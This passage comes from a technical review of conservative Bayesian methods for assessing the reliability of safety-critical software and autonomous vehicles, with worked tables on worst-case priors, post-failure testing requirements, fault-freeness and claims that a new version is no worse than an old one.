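Littlewood and Wright were not satisfied with their own table either, because under it software that fails late in a test faces a shorter second test than the first. They preferred to state the requirement as a chance of passing the next m demands. For m = 46 and a chance of 99.0%, a clean test again needs 4,602 demands, but one failure raises the total to 9,229, so software that fails on the last demand of the first test faces a second test of 4,627. They prove that the next test is always longer than the previous one for any m above 1.

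This rule is stricter because the chance of a failure in the next 46 demands is about 46 times the posterior mean, (k + 1)/(n + 2). The first failure doubles the numerator, so the test must be twice as long to bring the mean back down, whereas a 99% bound rises only from 4.61/n to 6.64/n.

Both rules assume that the repair leaves q unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair works, but Littlewood and Wright defend the assumption because the little field evidence available shows that the effects of single faults differ by several orders of magnitude, and some faults contribute almost nothing. The assumption is optimistic if the repair introduces a worse fault. That worry led to the regulator's proposal, and Littlewood and Wright concede that their model cannot represent it. Still, the survival rule always requires more testing than a restart would, so a regulator gives up nothing by adopting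 it instead.

### The worst case after a death on the road

The table gives the miles that Zhao and colleagues calculate are needed for 95% confidence in two claims about vehicles that have caused deaths. The worst-case row assumes an assessor who is 90% sure that the vehicles meet the goal. The goal (1.09 × 10^(−10) deaths per mile) and floor (10^(−15)) are the same as before.

| Method | 43 deaths, at most 8.72 × 10^(−9) per mile | One death, at most 4.12 × 10^(−9) per mile |
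|---|---|---|
| Labelled "classical" | 4.97 billion | 0.243 billion |
| Uniform prior | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.33 billion | 0.948 billion |
| Worst case, θ = 0.9 | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

The first row is based on a different question from the other three. In both columns, its mileage multiplied by the claimed rate gives the number of deaths, so the claimed bound is the observed rate. The row uses a formula from the RAND study *Driving to Safety*. Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is safer than human drivers if its true rate were 20% lower than theirs, or 8.72 × 10^(−9). Their answer, 4.97 billion miles, supports a claim that the fleet's rate is below the human rate of 1.09 × 10^(−8). For the claim at the head of the column, the same record gives only about 48% confidence under the uniform prior.

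The one-death figure is weaker still. Its formula relies on an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend for more than 30 failures. One death in 243 million miles gives 26% confidence that the true rate is no higher than the one claimed, and only 74% confidence that it is no higher than the human rate. A true classical bound would need one more mile than the uniform prior in each column.

### The role of the floor

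With no deaths, the worst-case method needs 186 million miles to support the claim of 4.12 × 10^(−9), about a quarter of what the uniform prior needs. With one death, it needs 3.88 billion miles, more than three times the uniform figure. This reversal comes from where the worst-case prior places the 90%.

After a clean record, the worst-case prior puts its 90% probability at the goal. After a death, it usually puts it at the floor, because a nearly perfect vehicle would hardly ever kill anyone. Over 3.88 billion miles, a vehicle at the goal has a 28% chance of causing exactly one death, while a vehicle at the floor has a chance of about one in 258,000. Under the worst-case prior, the death is therefore strong evidence against the assessor's belief that the vehicle meets the goal.

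In the one-death column, each mile without a death adds about b to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the claim. The miles have to raise the odds by the usual factor of 2.11, whose logarithm is 0.75, and also offset the death, which is b/ℓ times as likely at the bound as at the floor. That ratio is 4.1 million, and its logarithm is 15.2, so about 95% of the 3.88 billion miles are needed to offset it. The next table repeats the calculation with other floors.

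| Floor, in deaths per mile | Miles needed after one death |
|---|---|
| just below the goal of 1.09 × 10^(−10) | 1.09 billion |
| 10^(−11) | 1.65 billion |
| 10^(−12) | 2.20 billion |
| 10^(−15) | 3.88 billion |
| 0 | no distance is enough |

Each tenfold cut in the floor adds 0.56 billion miles to the driving required. If the floor is zero, the whole 90% of prior probability can be assigned to a fatality rate of zero. One death rules out that rate, leaving only the 10% assigned to rates that violate the claim.

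Zhao and colleagues say that analysts should estimate the floor from historical statistics of fatal hardware failures. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so a rate of 10^(−15) per mile would mean about one death every 330 years nationwide. Tyres and engines can hardly be that safe, and a floor taken from real records would probably cut the requirement considerably. This is counterintuitive, because assuming that the vehicle cannot be extremely safe makes the safety claim easier to support.

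The choice of prior matters even more for a given record. Suppose a vehicle causes one death in 275 million miles, and the claim is that it is as safe as a human driver. Confidence in the claim is 80% under the uniform prior and 89% under the Jeffreys prior, compared with 95.0% and 98.6% if there had been no death. For the assessor with θ = 0.9, the death lowers confidence from 99.4% to 0.002%. That confidence would be 1.6% with a floor of 10^(−12) and 64% with a floor just below the goal.

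A death changes the break-even prior confidence just as much. Without a death, it is 49% for the uniform prior. With one death and a floor of 10^(−15), matching the uniform prior's 435 million miles requires a prior doubt of no more than one in 1.8 million.

With 43 deaths, the floor only partly explains the high requirement. Forty-three deaths in 6.40 billion miles is 62 times the goal rate, so the vehicle misses its goal, although it may well satisfy the claim. The assessor stated no probability for rates between the goal and the claimed bound, and the worst-case prior puts none there. Even with a floor just below the goal, the requirement would be about 22 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues defend the high figures on the grounds that avoiding unwitting optimism protects the public. That is fair if the assessor has no view of the middle range. An assessor who thinks a vehicle could miss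 an ambitious goal and still be safer than a human driver should say so beforehand, which would lower the requirement.

### Making up for one death

In the 2019 version of their study, Zhao and colleagues give the fatal Uber crash in Arizona as an example of a situation a regulator may face. A company has driven far enough without a death to support a claim. Then a death occurs, and no evidence points to a design fault. The company attributes the death to bad luck and asks to keep testing. The table shows how many more miles it would need to drive without a death to restore the same claim with 95% confidence, recomputed from their formula for θ = 0.9 and a floor of 10^(−15).

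| Clean miles before the death | Claim supported, in deaths per mile | Extra clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 1.09 × 10^(−8) | 1.5 billion |
| 839 million | 1.0 × 10^(−9) | 13.7 billion |
| 20 billion | 1.46 × 10^(−10) | 66 billion |
| 98 billion | 1.17 × 10^(−10) | 8.9 billion |
| without limit | approaching the goal | approaching 9.2 billion |

If the company had a failure just after demonstrating human-level safety, it would have to drive about 1.5 billion more miles under the conservative prior, more than twenty times the distance it had already driven. Under the uniform prior, it would need 160 million more. For claims well above the goal, the extra distance under the conservative prior is about ln(b/ℓ)/b, which does not depend on θ or the required confidence. An assessor who was only 10% sure of the goal would therefore require about the same extra distance.

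The extra distance grows at first because a tighter claim is harder to restore. It then shrinks because the clean mileage needed for a claim close to the goal grows very fast, while the total needed with one death grows slowly. When that total reaches 106 billion miles, a vehicle at the goal would cause 11.6 deaths on average, and exactly one death would be as improbable for it as for a vehicle at the floor. Beyond that distance, the worst-case prior moves the 90% back to the goal and the floor no longer matters.

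Zhao and colleagues prove that the extra distance then approaches 1/ε, the average distance between deaths for a vehicle exactly at the goal. A death multiplies the odds against the claim by b/ε, which adds about (b − ε)/ε to the log odds when b is close to ε. Each mile without a death subtracts b − ε, so it takes about 1/ε miles to cancel the death. This limit is sensible, but it applies only after about 100 billion miles.

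### Why two stated ranges are not enough

A floor of zero also weakens claims about surviving future demands. Salako and Muhammad show that if the assessor has stated probabilities only for q below and above a single boundary, one failure reduces the worst-case chance of passing the next m demands to zero. No number of successes can raise it again.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that q is at most 0.0001 and has set no lower limit on q, and the software then fails once in 10,000 demands. The worst-case prior puts the 90% at zero, which the failure rules out. The remaining 10% then carries all the probability, wherever it lies, and the worst place for it is close to 1, where the software nearly always fails. The 9,999 successes do not improve the bound, because the prior gives no probability to any smaller nonzero value of q.

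The problem disappears if the assessor also gives some probability to a third range, between 0.000001 and 0.0001. Software in that range fails occasionally but usually works, so each success moves probability towards it. The worst-case chance of passing the next m demands then rises towards (1 − 0.0001)^m but never exceeds it. A positive floor ℓ also removes the problem, because it gives the range from zero to ℓ a probability of zero and leaves the 90% on software that can fail.

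Salako and Muhammad expect readers to find a result of zero too conservative and call that reaction misguided. In their view, the method can be only as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow. To avoid a result of zero, an assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

Their logic is sound, but the zero is a poor description of the software. Suppose the 10% is at q = 0.5. The chance of only one failure in 10,000 demands is then smaller than 10^(−3000), and anyone with that prior would abandon it on seeing the record. Conservative Bayesian inference still allows it, because priors are compared only by the posterior value they give, regardless of how badly they predicted the test results.

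The zero also disappears if the assessor gives the middle range any probability. The table again covers the claim that q is at most 0.001 with 95% confidence, for software that has failed once. The assessor is 90% sure that q is at most 0.0001 and puts some of that 90% on values above 0.000001.

| Probability that q is between 0.000001 and 0.0001 | Total demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|
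| 50% | 8,250 |
| 1% | 12,200 |
| one in a million | 21,400 |
| one in ten billion | 30,600 |
| none stated | no number is enough |

The required test length grows only logarithmically as the assessor's belief in slightly imperfect software shrinks, so even a tiny belief gives a finite test. The impossible case arises when the assessor states no belief about the middle range, and hardly any engineer who left it out would have meant that such software cannot exist. The assessor has to state this belief before the test begins, because adding it after a failure means choosing a prior to rescue the claim.

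## Is a prior that is cautious for one claim cautious for every claim?

A worst-case prior is the worst case for only one claim. After a test without failures, the prior that gives the least confidence in a bound places the assessor's doubt, the probability that the bound is exceeded, just above the bound. But software with a failure probability just above a bound of 0.001 still passes about 999 demands in a thousand. The same prior is therefore a mild assumption when estimating how likely the next demand is to fail, or whether the software will get through the next thousand demands without failure.

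### The chance that the next demand fails

A safety calculation for a whole plant needs the probability that a system fails on its next demand, which is the mean of q. Bishop and colleagues worked out the worst case for this probability.

Suppose an assessor is sure, with probability 1 − x, that q is at most ε, so that x is the doubt. Before any testing, the chance of failure is highest if the 1 − x sits at ε and all the doubt sits at q = 1, on software that always fails. The mean is then ε(1 − x) + x, or

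x + ε − xε

This is always larger than x, however small ε is. An engineer who is 99% sure that q is at most 0.00001 can therefore claim no better than 0.01001. To claim 0.001 from a belief that q is at most 0.0001, the engineer must be 99.91% sure of that belief. Bishop and colleagues thought this too conservative to be useful, but the result applies only to software that nobody has tested.

Software that always fails cannot pass even one demand, so after a passed test the worst-case prior must place the doubt below 1. Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst prior after n demands without a failure still has two points, with probability 1 − x at ε and probability x at a value z that depends on n. The doubt contributes to the posterior mean in proportion to z(1 − z)^n, the chance that software with failure probability z passes all n demands and then fails. This chance is small if z is high,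 because the software is unlikely to pass the test, and small if z is low, because it is unlikely to fail on the next demand. It is largest at z = 1/(n + 1). The worst z is slightly higher, at (1 + nM)/(n + 1), where M is the worst-case posterior mean, so an analyst has to solve for z and M together.

The table follows an assessor who is 99% sure that q is at most 0.0005.

| Demands passed | Where the 1% doubt sits | Worst-case chance that the next demand fails |
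|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.00050 |

Fifty demands cut the figure by a factor of 18 because they remove most of the doubt about very bad software, which accounted for nearly all of the figure before testing. They provide almost no evidence about whether q is nearer 0.0005 or 0.001. No amount of testing brings the figure below 0.0005, because the prior places the other 99% of its probability there.

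Each row of the table uses a different prior. An analyst who kept the top row's prior, which puts 1% probability on software that always fails, would put the chance of failure at 0.0005 after one passed demand. The worst case after that demand is six times as high. A prior that is cautious before a test can therefore be optimistic after it, even for the same claim.

### A chance that the software has no faults

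An assessor can get a worst-case mean below 0.0005 by stating some probability that the software has no faults, so that q is exactly zero. Bishop and colleagues work out the worst-case mean for this case too. In the table below, the assessor is still 99% sure that q is at most 0.0005, and the columns differ only in how much of that 99% is assigned to the software having no faults.

| Demands passed | None stated | 10% on no faults | 50% on no faults | 90% on no faults |
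|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0104 | 0.0102 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.00085 | 0.00080 | 0.00060 | 0.00040 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.00052 | 0.00032 | 0.00012 |
| 100 | 0.00054 | 0.00048 | 0.00028 | 0.00008 |

Before testing, the probability of no faults hardly affects the worst-case mean, because the 1% doubt accounts for most of the mean in every column, but after 100 demands the effect is large. If the probability of no faults is positive, however small, the worst-case mean approaches zero as the test gets longer.

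Bishop and colleagues also use the same worst-case prior to calculate how likely the software is to be free of faults after the test. For an assessor who starts with an even chance of no faults, they report 62% after 1,000 demands without a failure. They call this value conservative, but the assessor's statements allow a lower one. Their prior puts another 49% at a failure probability of 0.0005, which 1,000 clean demands make noticeably less likely. Suppose that 49% sits at one in a billion instead, and the 1% doubt just above 0.0005. Software that fails once in a billion demands would almost certainly pass the test, as fault-free software would, so the chance of no faults rises only from 50% to 50.2%. However long the test, the worst case never exceeds about 50.5%.

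In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) find the worst-case prior for the probability of surviving future demands. They warn that it would be wrong to take a percentile, or a probability of no faults, from the same prior and treat it as conservative.

### One belief, three worst cases

One example covers all three kinds of claim. An assessor is 90% sure that q is at most 0.0005, and the software then passes 50 demands. The assessor wants to know the confidence that q is at most 0.001, the chance that the next demand fails, and the chance that the software passes the next 50 demands.

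Each worst-case prior puts 90% of its probability at 0.0005, and they differ only in where they put the other 10%. For the bound, the 10% sits just above 0.001, and for the mean it sits at 0.0209. For survival, it sits at the value w for which (1 − w)^m = S × n/(n + m), a result from Salako and Muhammad. Here S is the worst-case chance of passing the next m demands after n without a failure. The value of w falls from 0.0148 for the next 50 demands to 0.0036 for the next 1,000, because a longer run gives software that fails less often more chances to fail.

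| Location of the 10% | Confidence that q is at most 0.001 | Chance that the next demand fails | Chance of passing the next 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| just above 0.001, worst for the bound | 90.2% | 0.00055 | 97.3% |
| 0.0209, worst for the mean | 96.2% | 0.00128 | 95.1% |
| 0.0148, worst for survival | 94.9% | 0.00123 | 95.0% |

An analyst who used the prior for the mean to support the bound would report 3.8% doubt instead of 9.8%. Using the prior for the bound to estimate the mean would give less than half the worst-case chance of failure. The priors for the mean and for survival are closer to each other, and they are identical for a single future demand, because the chance of passing it is one minus the mean.

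Zhao and colleagues make the same two swaps for a vehicle that has driven without a fatality, and both give optimistic answers. A swap cannot make the answer too pessimistic, because a prior borrowed from another claim also fits the assessor's statements, so its answer can only match the worst case or be more favourable.

Their curves meet at one test length, where the two priors coincide. In the case above, this is after about 2,080 demands, when the doubt in the mean's prior has moved down to 0.001. After 2,100 demands the doubt lies below 0.001, so every value of q that the prior allows satisfies the claim. The mean's prior then gives 100% confidence in the bound, while the worst-case confidence is 96%.

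The claim that matters depends on the decision. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, consider developers who put a few autonomous vehicles on the road and enlarge the fleet as it drives safely. Showing in advance that the accident rate meets society's target would take an impractical amount of driving. Showing that the fleet has a 90% chance of causing no accident over the next year is more feasible, and a regulator or insurer can act on that claim. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much further a fleet can drive before its chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit. Safe driving increases that distance, but a growing fleet covers it sooner.

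A claim that software will keep running without failure can rest on very little prior belief. In Strigini and Povyakalo's analysis, the assessor states only a probability that the software has no faults. If that probability is 50%, software that has run for a year without failure has at least an 83% chance of running for another year of equal use without failure. If it is 90%, the chance is at least 97%.

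### What a worst-case mean does guarantee

Bishop and colleagues write that it would be incorrect to estimate the chance of surviving m demands as (1 − M)^m, where M is the worst-case mean. They recommend finding the worst-case prior for survival instead. The estimate is still useful, because it never overstates the chance of survival.

*Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) proves that, for any distribution of q with mean M, the chance of surviving m demands is at least (1 − M)^m. This is because (1 − q)^m falls steeply at first and then flattens as q rises, so the systems with q below M raise the average chance of survival more than those with q above M lower it. For example, suppose q is equally likely to be 0 or 0.02. The mean is 0.01, and a system with exactly that q would survive 100 demands 37% of the time. The mixture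 survives 57% of the time, because half of the systems never fail.

In the example with 50 passed demands, every prior that fits the assessor's statements has a posterior mean of at most 0.00128. Each therefore gives at least a 93.8% chance of passing the next 50, since (1 − 0.00128)^50 = 0.938. The true worst case is 95.0%. Bishop and colleagues are right that 93.8% is not the worst case, but it is still safe for an assessor to report it. Strigini and Wright include the 2011 result among those their theorem converts into statements about survival.

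The worst-case confidence in the bound also gives a safe figure for the probability of passing 50 demands. With probability at least 90.2%, q is at most 0.001, and such software passes 50 demands at least 95.1% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 85.8%. The table compares the safe and unsafe methods.

| Method | Next 50 demands | Next 1,000 demands | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case prior for survival | 95.0% | 55.6% | exact |
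| (1 − M)^m from the worst-case mean | 93.8% | 27.8% | safe but loose |
| Worst-case confidence times 0.999^m | 85.8% | 33.2% | safe but loose |
| Prior that is worst for the mean | 95.1% | 58.3% | unsafe |
| Prior that is worst for the bound | 97.3% | 58.3% | unsafe |

The safe methods take a bound that holds for every admissible prior and apply an inequality that holds for every distribution. The unsafe methods reuse the prior itself, which may not be the least favourable one for the new claim. The safe methods become more pessimistic as the number of future demands grows. For the next 1,000 demands, the survival probability calculated from the mean is only half the true worst case, so a regulator relying on it might reject software that deserved approval.

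Strigini and Wright point out that the looseness makes the mean failure probability a poor basis for comparing systems. A system whose failure probability is almost certainly 0.0001 has a 90.5% chance of surviving 1,000 demands. Another system has a 1% chance of always failing and a 99% chance of never failing. Its mean is 0.01, a hundred times higher, but it has a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 demands. A lower mean guarantees higher reliability only up to a number of demands roughly equal to the ratio of the two means, here about 100.

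The guarantee also assumes a single unknown failure probability. Suppose a reactor has two protection systems, and an accident requires both to fail on the same demand. For each system, an assessor gives a 1% chance that the failure probability q is 0.1 and a 99% chance that it is zero, so each mean is 0.001. Multiplying the means gives a one in a million chance that both fail. But if both doubts come from the same source, such as a possible mistake in a shared specification, then either both systems have q = 0.1 or neither does, and the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand. Strigini and Wright show that, when doubts about the two systems can be linked in any way, the guarantee holds only for pairs too unreliable to be of practical interest.

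### A wider prior is not a more cautious one

Analysts often widen a prior to be cautious. Strigini and Wright find this advice in the handbook Atwood and colleagues wrote for the US nuclear regulator, and in a tutorial that recommends noninformative priors because their heavy tails tend to be conservative. The table shows the effect, before any testing, of widening a prior while keeping its mean at 0.001.

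| Prior | 99% bound on q | Chance of surviving 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| q is exactly 0.001 | 0.001 | 37% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.0046 | 50% |
| Beta(0.1, 99.9) | 0.016 | 79% |

Among priors with the same mean, the widest gives the most cautious bound on the failure probability but the least cautious estimate of survival. It includes a few more very unreliable systems and many more very reliable ones. The unreliable systems raise the bound, but they lower the chance of survival by less than the reliable ones raise it, because a system's survival ends at its first failure and later failures don't count.

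If an expert's mean is right, the dangerous error is to overstate the uncertainty, because that makes the predicted chance of survival too high. Safety engineers usually worry about the opposite error, an overconfident expert who states too narrow a range, but in this case that makes the prediction pessimistic. Strigini and Wright imagine a regulator and a manufacturer who have agreed on a mean. If the regulator then insists on a wide interval around it for prudence, the predicted chance of survival rises.

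A regulator may still have good reasons to prefer the narrower distribution. If an accident showed that an approved system had been very dangerous all along, the public would be unlikely to accept that the system had been the better bet. But this concern about accountability does not make the wider prior's survival figure conservative.

### A newborn's positive test

For some claims, a high bound on an error rate is the optimistic choice. Winkler and colleagues became interested in zero-event data when the newborn daughter of one of them, James Smith, tested positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her family needed to know how likely she was to have the disorder.

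About one child in 250,000 has it, and the test detects it 99.9% of the time. The remaining input is the false-positive rate, the probability q that a healthy child tests positive, for which the record was 13,000 trials without an event. Bayes' rule divides the chance of a true positive by the chance of any positive:

chance of disorder = (0.000004 × 0.999) / (0.000004 × 0.999 + 0.999996 × q)

The rule of three gives a 95% bound on q of 3/13,000, or 0.00023. Using this bound in the formula as a cautious value of q gives a 1.8% chance that the child has the disorder (the rounded inputs printed in the paper give 1.7%). A higher assumed rate of false alarms makes a positive result more likely to be a false alarm.

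Winkler and colleagues used the posterior mean instead, because q enters the formula as the chance that a single healthy child tests positive. After consulting medical experts, they chose a Beta(1, 999) prior, which gives a posterior mean of 1/14,000 and a 5.3% chance of the disorder, about three times the supposedly conservative figure. Setting q to the observed false-positive rate of zero would give a 100% chance of the disorder.

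The default priors also swap roles here. The posterior mean is 1/13,002 under the uniform prior and half that under the Jeffreys prior, so the chance of the disorder is 4.9% and 9.4% respectively. The Jeffreys prior gives the lower, less cautious bound on a failure probability but the higher chance of the disorder after a positive result.

Safety monitors in vehicles can also make two kinds of error, intervening needlessly or failing to intervene in time. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider logs that record a monitor's failures but not which kind of error each one was. They find that an assessor who tries to use these logs conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

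## Where can the prior confidence come from?

The amount of testing the worst-case method requires depends most on θ, the assessor's prior confidence that the system meets the goal ε. The test results cannot show whether the assessor chose the right θ, so θ has to come from other evidence.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the assessor look at similar systems that passed similar checks and find the fraction that turned out, after long operation, to have no safety faults. The assessor would lower this figure to allow for doubtful data, and could raise it if the new system ran without failure in simulation. They add that the prior confidence θ must be high enough to justify letting the vehicle onto public roads, which an assessor with θ = 0.1 could hardly argue.

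### Development quality

A company may argue that its new system is good because its earlier ones were. Littlewood and Strigini treat each past project as a trial that succeeds if the product meets its target. Starting from a uniform prior on the method's success rate, n successes in n projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project succeeds. Eight successes therefore support θ = 0.9, and 98 support θ = 0.99. This argument again relies on a default prior, this time for the method's success rate, and the choice of prior matters just as much. Under the Jeffreys prior, four successes would be enough for θ = 0.9.

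They consider even this formula optimistic, because a new product is rarely as similar to the old ones as the formula assumes, and engineers have no accepted measure of similarity between software projects. A company also has to know that its past products met their targets, which takes years of operation if the target is demanding.

Adherence to a standard is weaker evidence still. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) mentions, without endorsing it, an argument that software developed to the strictest level of the safety standard IEC 61508 has a 90% chance of having a failure probability of at most 0.0001. Justifying the 90% figure would require a record of how software built that way had performed.

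### Formal verification

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program matches its specification. Such a proof can support a high θ for a very small ε, since a correct program never fails. Littlewood and colleagues suggest basing θ on how effective the verification tools have been in the past.

Littlewood and Strigini describe two ways a proof can mislead. The proof can contain a mistake, and an assessor who found it would still not know how often the program fails. The specification can also misdescribe what the program has to do in the real world, and better proof techniques do not remove that risk. In 1993 they thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. Engineers have since verified larger programs, including the operating-system kernel seL4, which Salako and Muhammad cite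 among their examples of evidence.

### Simple safety subsystems

Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that engineers could not prove the correctness of the machine-learning software that autonomous vehicles rely on. But a separate monitor that only has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop could be simple enough to verify by conventional methods, and confidence in the monitor could then support confidence in the vehicle.

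*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) gives the arithmetic. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in a thousand, and there is a 1% chance that the monitor has any fault. In the worst case, a faulty monitor fails whenever the main system does. The chance that both fail on a demand is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby published this result in 2012. It assumes that a main-system failure on a given demand is no evidence about whether the monitor has faults, but it does not require two faulty systems to fail independently.

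Both inputs are uncertain in practice, and the doubts add up, so an assessor who is 95% sure of each can be 90% sure of their product. The argument fails if the monitor cannot detect the danger, and retraining the main software can change which dangers the monitor has to detect.

### The record of similar systems

Zhao and colleagues also examined how much a good record can raise confidence in a development process. An assessor can see that earlier products ran without failure, but not whether they were free of faults. In their simplified example, a product either has no faults or fails on average once in a thousand demands. The assessor starts with a 5% chance that fewer than 90% of the products from this process are fault-free, and a 10% chance that fewer than 99% are. The table shows the worst-case values of these two probabilities after different records.

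| Record without failures | Doubt that 90% of products are fault-free | Doubt that 99% are |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 10% |
| 10 products, 10,000 demands each | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| 10 products, 1,000,000 demands each | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| 50 products, 10,000 demands each | 0.05% | 5.3% |

A faulty product would almost certainly fail within 10,000 demands, so operating each product for longer adds almost nothing to the prior confidence. More products do help, but few companies have fifty comparable ones.

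The two starting statements alone imply at least a 93.6% chance that the next product has no faults, and the ten clean products raise this lower bound to 96.5%. An assessor who states only one of the two doubts learns nothing from any record, because the worst-case prior then gives every possible process almost the same success rate.

### A chance that the software has no faults

*Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) argues that, for very simple software, an assessor may find it easier to believe that the designers made no mistakes than that they made mistakes causing only one failure in a billion demands. Confidence that there are no faults is also useful, since a 99% chance of no faults gives at least a 99% chance of surviving any number of demands.

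In the worst case, testing can hardly raise the probability of no faults, as in the earlier example of an assessor who started at 50%. For an assessor who starts with a 90% chance of no faults and a 5% chance that q is above 0.001, this worst-case probability never exceeds 94.7%.

Zhao and colleagues thought that no reasonable assessor would hold the worst-case prior, which puts the remaining 5% on software that almost never fails. They required the prior for faulty software to follow a smooth Beta curve with a single peak, and after 10,000 demands without a failure, the chance of no faults rose to 99.3%. That gain comes from the curve, which gives faulty software only a 0.07% chance of failing less often than once in a million demands. An assessor has reason to doubt this, because Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors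 only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

### A better system than the old one

When engineers replace a system that has a long record, the natural claim is that the new one is no worse. Regulators accept versions of this argument. French railway safety law requires changes to leave a system at least as safe as before, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

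An assessor who is certain that a new system is no worse than the old one might use the probability distribution for the old system's q as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this can be optimistic once the new system has passed some tests, even though it gives no credit for any improvement.

For example, the old system's failure probability could be 0.01 or 0.0001, with equal probability. The new system might be exactly as good as the old one in both cases, or it might be better in the bad case, with a failure probability of 0.00138 instead of 0.01.

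| | Same as the old system | Better in the bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next demand fails, before testing | 0.00505 | 0.00074 |
| Chance of passing 1,000 demands in the bad case | 0.004% | 25% |
| Probability of the bad case after 1,000 clean demands | 0.005% | 22% |
| Chance that the next demand fails, after testing | 0.00010 | 0.00038 |

Before testing, copying the old distribution gives the highest chance of failure that the assessor's beliefs allow. After a test of 1,000 demands with no failures, it gives only about a quarter of the worst-case figure. Software that fails once in a hundred demands almost never passes such a test, so the test nearly rules it out. Software that fails about once in 700 demands often passes, so the assessor still has to allow for it. An improvement from the first rate to the second makes bad software harder to detect.

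The error from copying an old system's distribution as the prior for a new system grows with testing. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's distribution is Beta(0.9, 900), with a mean of about 0.001. After 100,000 demands without a failure, copying that distribution gives the new system a mean of 0.0000089, while the worst-case mean is 0.000026.

### Partial claims of improvement

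Engineers can rarely be certain that a change has made nothing worse. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, study partial claims, in which the assessor gives a probability φ that version B of a system is no worse than version A. The same mathematics applies when one system moves from environment A to environment B.

They describe six kinds of evidence that B is no worse than A. A better development process tends to produce better products, but B could still be an unusually poor one. Removing known defects helps unless the repair introduces new ones. If B is A with an independent safety monitor added, B should be no worse whatever A's failure probability is, so this evidence can support a very high prior confidence φ.

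The other three concern the environment. Engineers can test a system under conditions that make hardware failures more frequent than in real use, or give it more of the demands that tend to expose software faults. The hardware argument holds whatever the failure probability is, but the software argument relies on experience with other systems and applies only to averages. The last kind is the good record of a commercial product that moves to a gentler environment. Littlewood and colleagues mention a case in which this confidence was misplaced, when engineers reused the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5.

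Historical frequencies could supply φ here too. For a bug fix, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious value, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to damage it.

### Miles driven by an earlier version

Zhao and colleagues worked out how far version B of a vehicle must drive after version A has driven n_A miles without a fatality. The assessor is sure with probability θ that A meets the goal ε, and with probability φ that B is no worse than A. The claim is that B's fatality rate is at most b. If φ is above 1 − θ, the worst-case prior allows three possibilities:

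- both versions are exactly at the goal, with probability θ + φ − 1
- both are just worse than b, with probability 1 − θ
- A is at the floor ℓ and B is just worse than b, with probability 1 − φ

After B drives n_B miles without a fatality, the likelihoods of the combined record are (1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B), (1 − b)^(n_A + n_B) and (1 − ℓ)^(n_A) (1 − b)^(n_B). The confidence in B is the first likelihood times its prior probability, divided by the sum of all three such products. If φ is 1 − θ or less, the worst-case confidence is zero.

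Suppose A has driven the 69 million miles that the assessor with θ = 0.9 requires of a single version. If B is certainly no worse, it needs no miles of its own. If φ is 99%, B needs about 19 million. At 80%, the paper reports about 170 million, though its formula gives 177 million. At the 50% suggested for a bug fix, the formula gives 303 million, more than the uniform prior requires with no earlier record.

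Assessing B from scratch with θ = 0.9 would take only 69 million miles, which makes the 80% result look paradoxical. The results differ because the 80% result assumes only that B is probably no worse than A, while the assessment from scratch assumes 90% confidence that B meets the goal. If separate evidence supports 90% for B, the assessor should state that as well.

The table shows how B's requirement changes with A's record.

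| Fatality-free miles by A | Miles B needs, φ = 99% | Miles B needs, φ = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 19 million | 177 million |
| 300 million | none | 162 million |
| 10 billion | none | 258 million |
| 20 billion | 59 million | 359 million |
| 100 billion | 867 million | 1.17 billion |

A's miles without a death help at first by making it unlikely that both versions are worse than a human driver. They cannot make it less likely that A is nearly perfect and B is unsafe, because a nearly perfect A would also have a clean record. Over 10 billion miles, a vehicle exactly at the goal has only a 34% chance of causing no death, while one at the floor would almost certainly cause none. A very long clean record therefore favours the possibility that A is nearly perfect, which in the worst-case prior comes with an unsafe B.

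An assessor who states only φ has not ruled out that B is unsafe only if A is extremely safe, though few engineers would believe this. When φ is 80%, most of B's mileage is needed to overcome that doubt.

### Similar statements, different claims

The wording of a claim of improvement also matters. The table applies formulas from Salako and colleagues to an example with a goal of 10^(−10) fatalities per mile and a claimed bound of 10^(−8). Version A has driven 75.5 million miles without a fatality, enough for 95% confidence in the bound for A alone, while version B has not driven at all.

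| What the assessor states | Worst-case confidence in B |
|---|---|
| 90% that A meets the goal; 95% that B is no worse than A | 89.7% |
| 90% that each version meets the goal; 95% that B is no worse than A | 92.0% |
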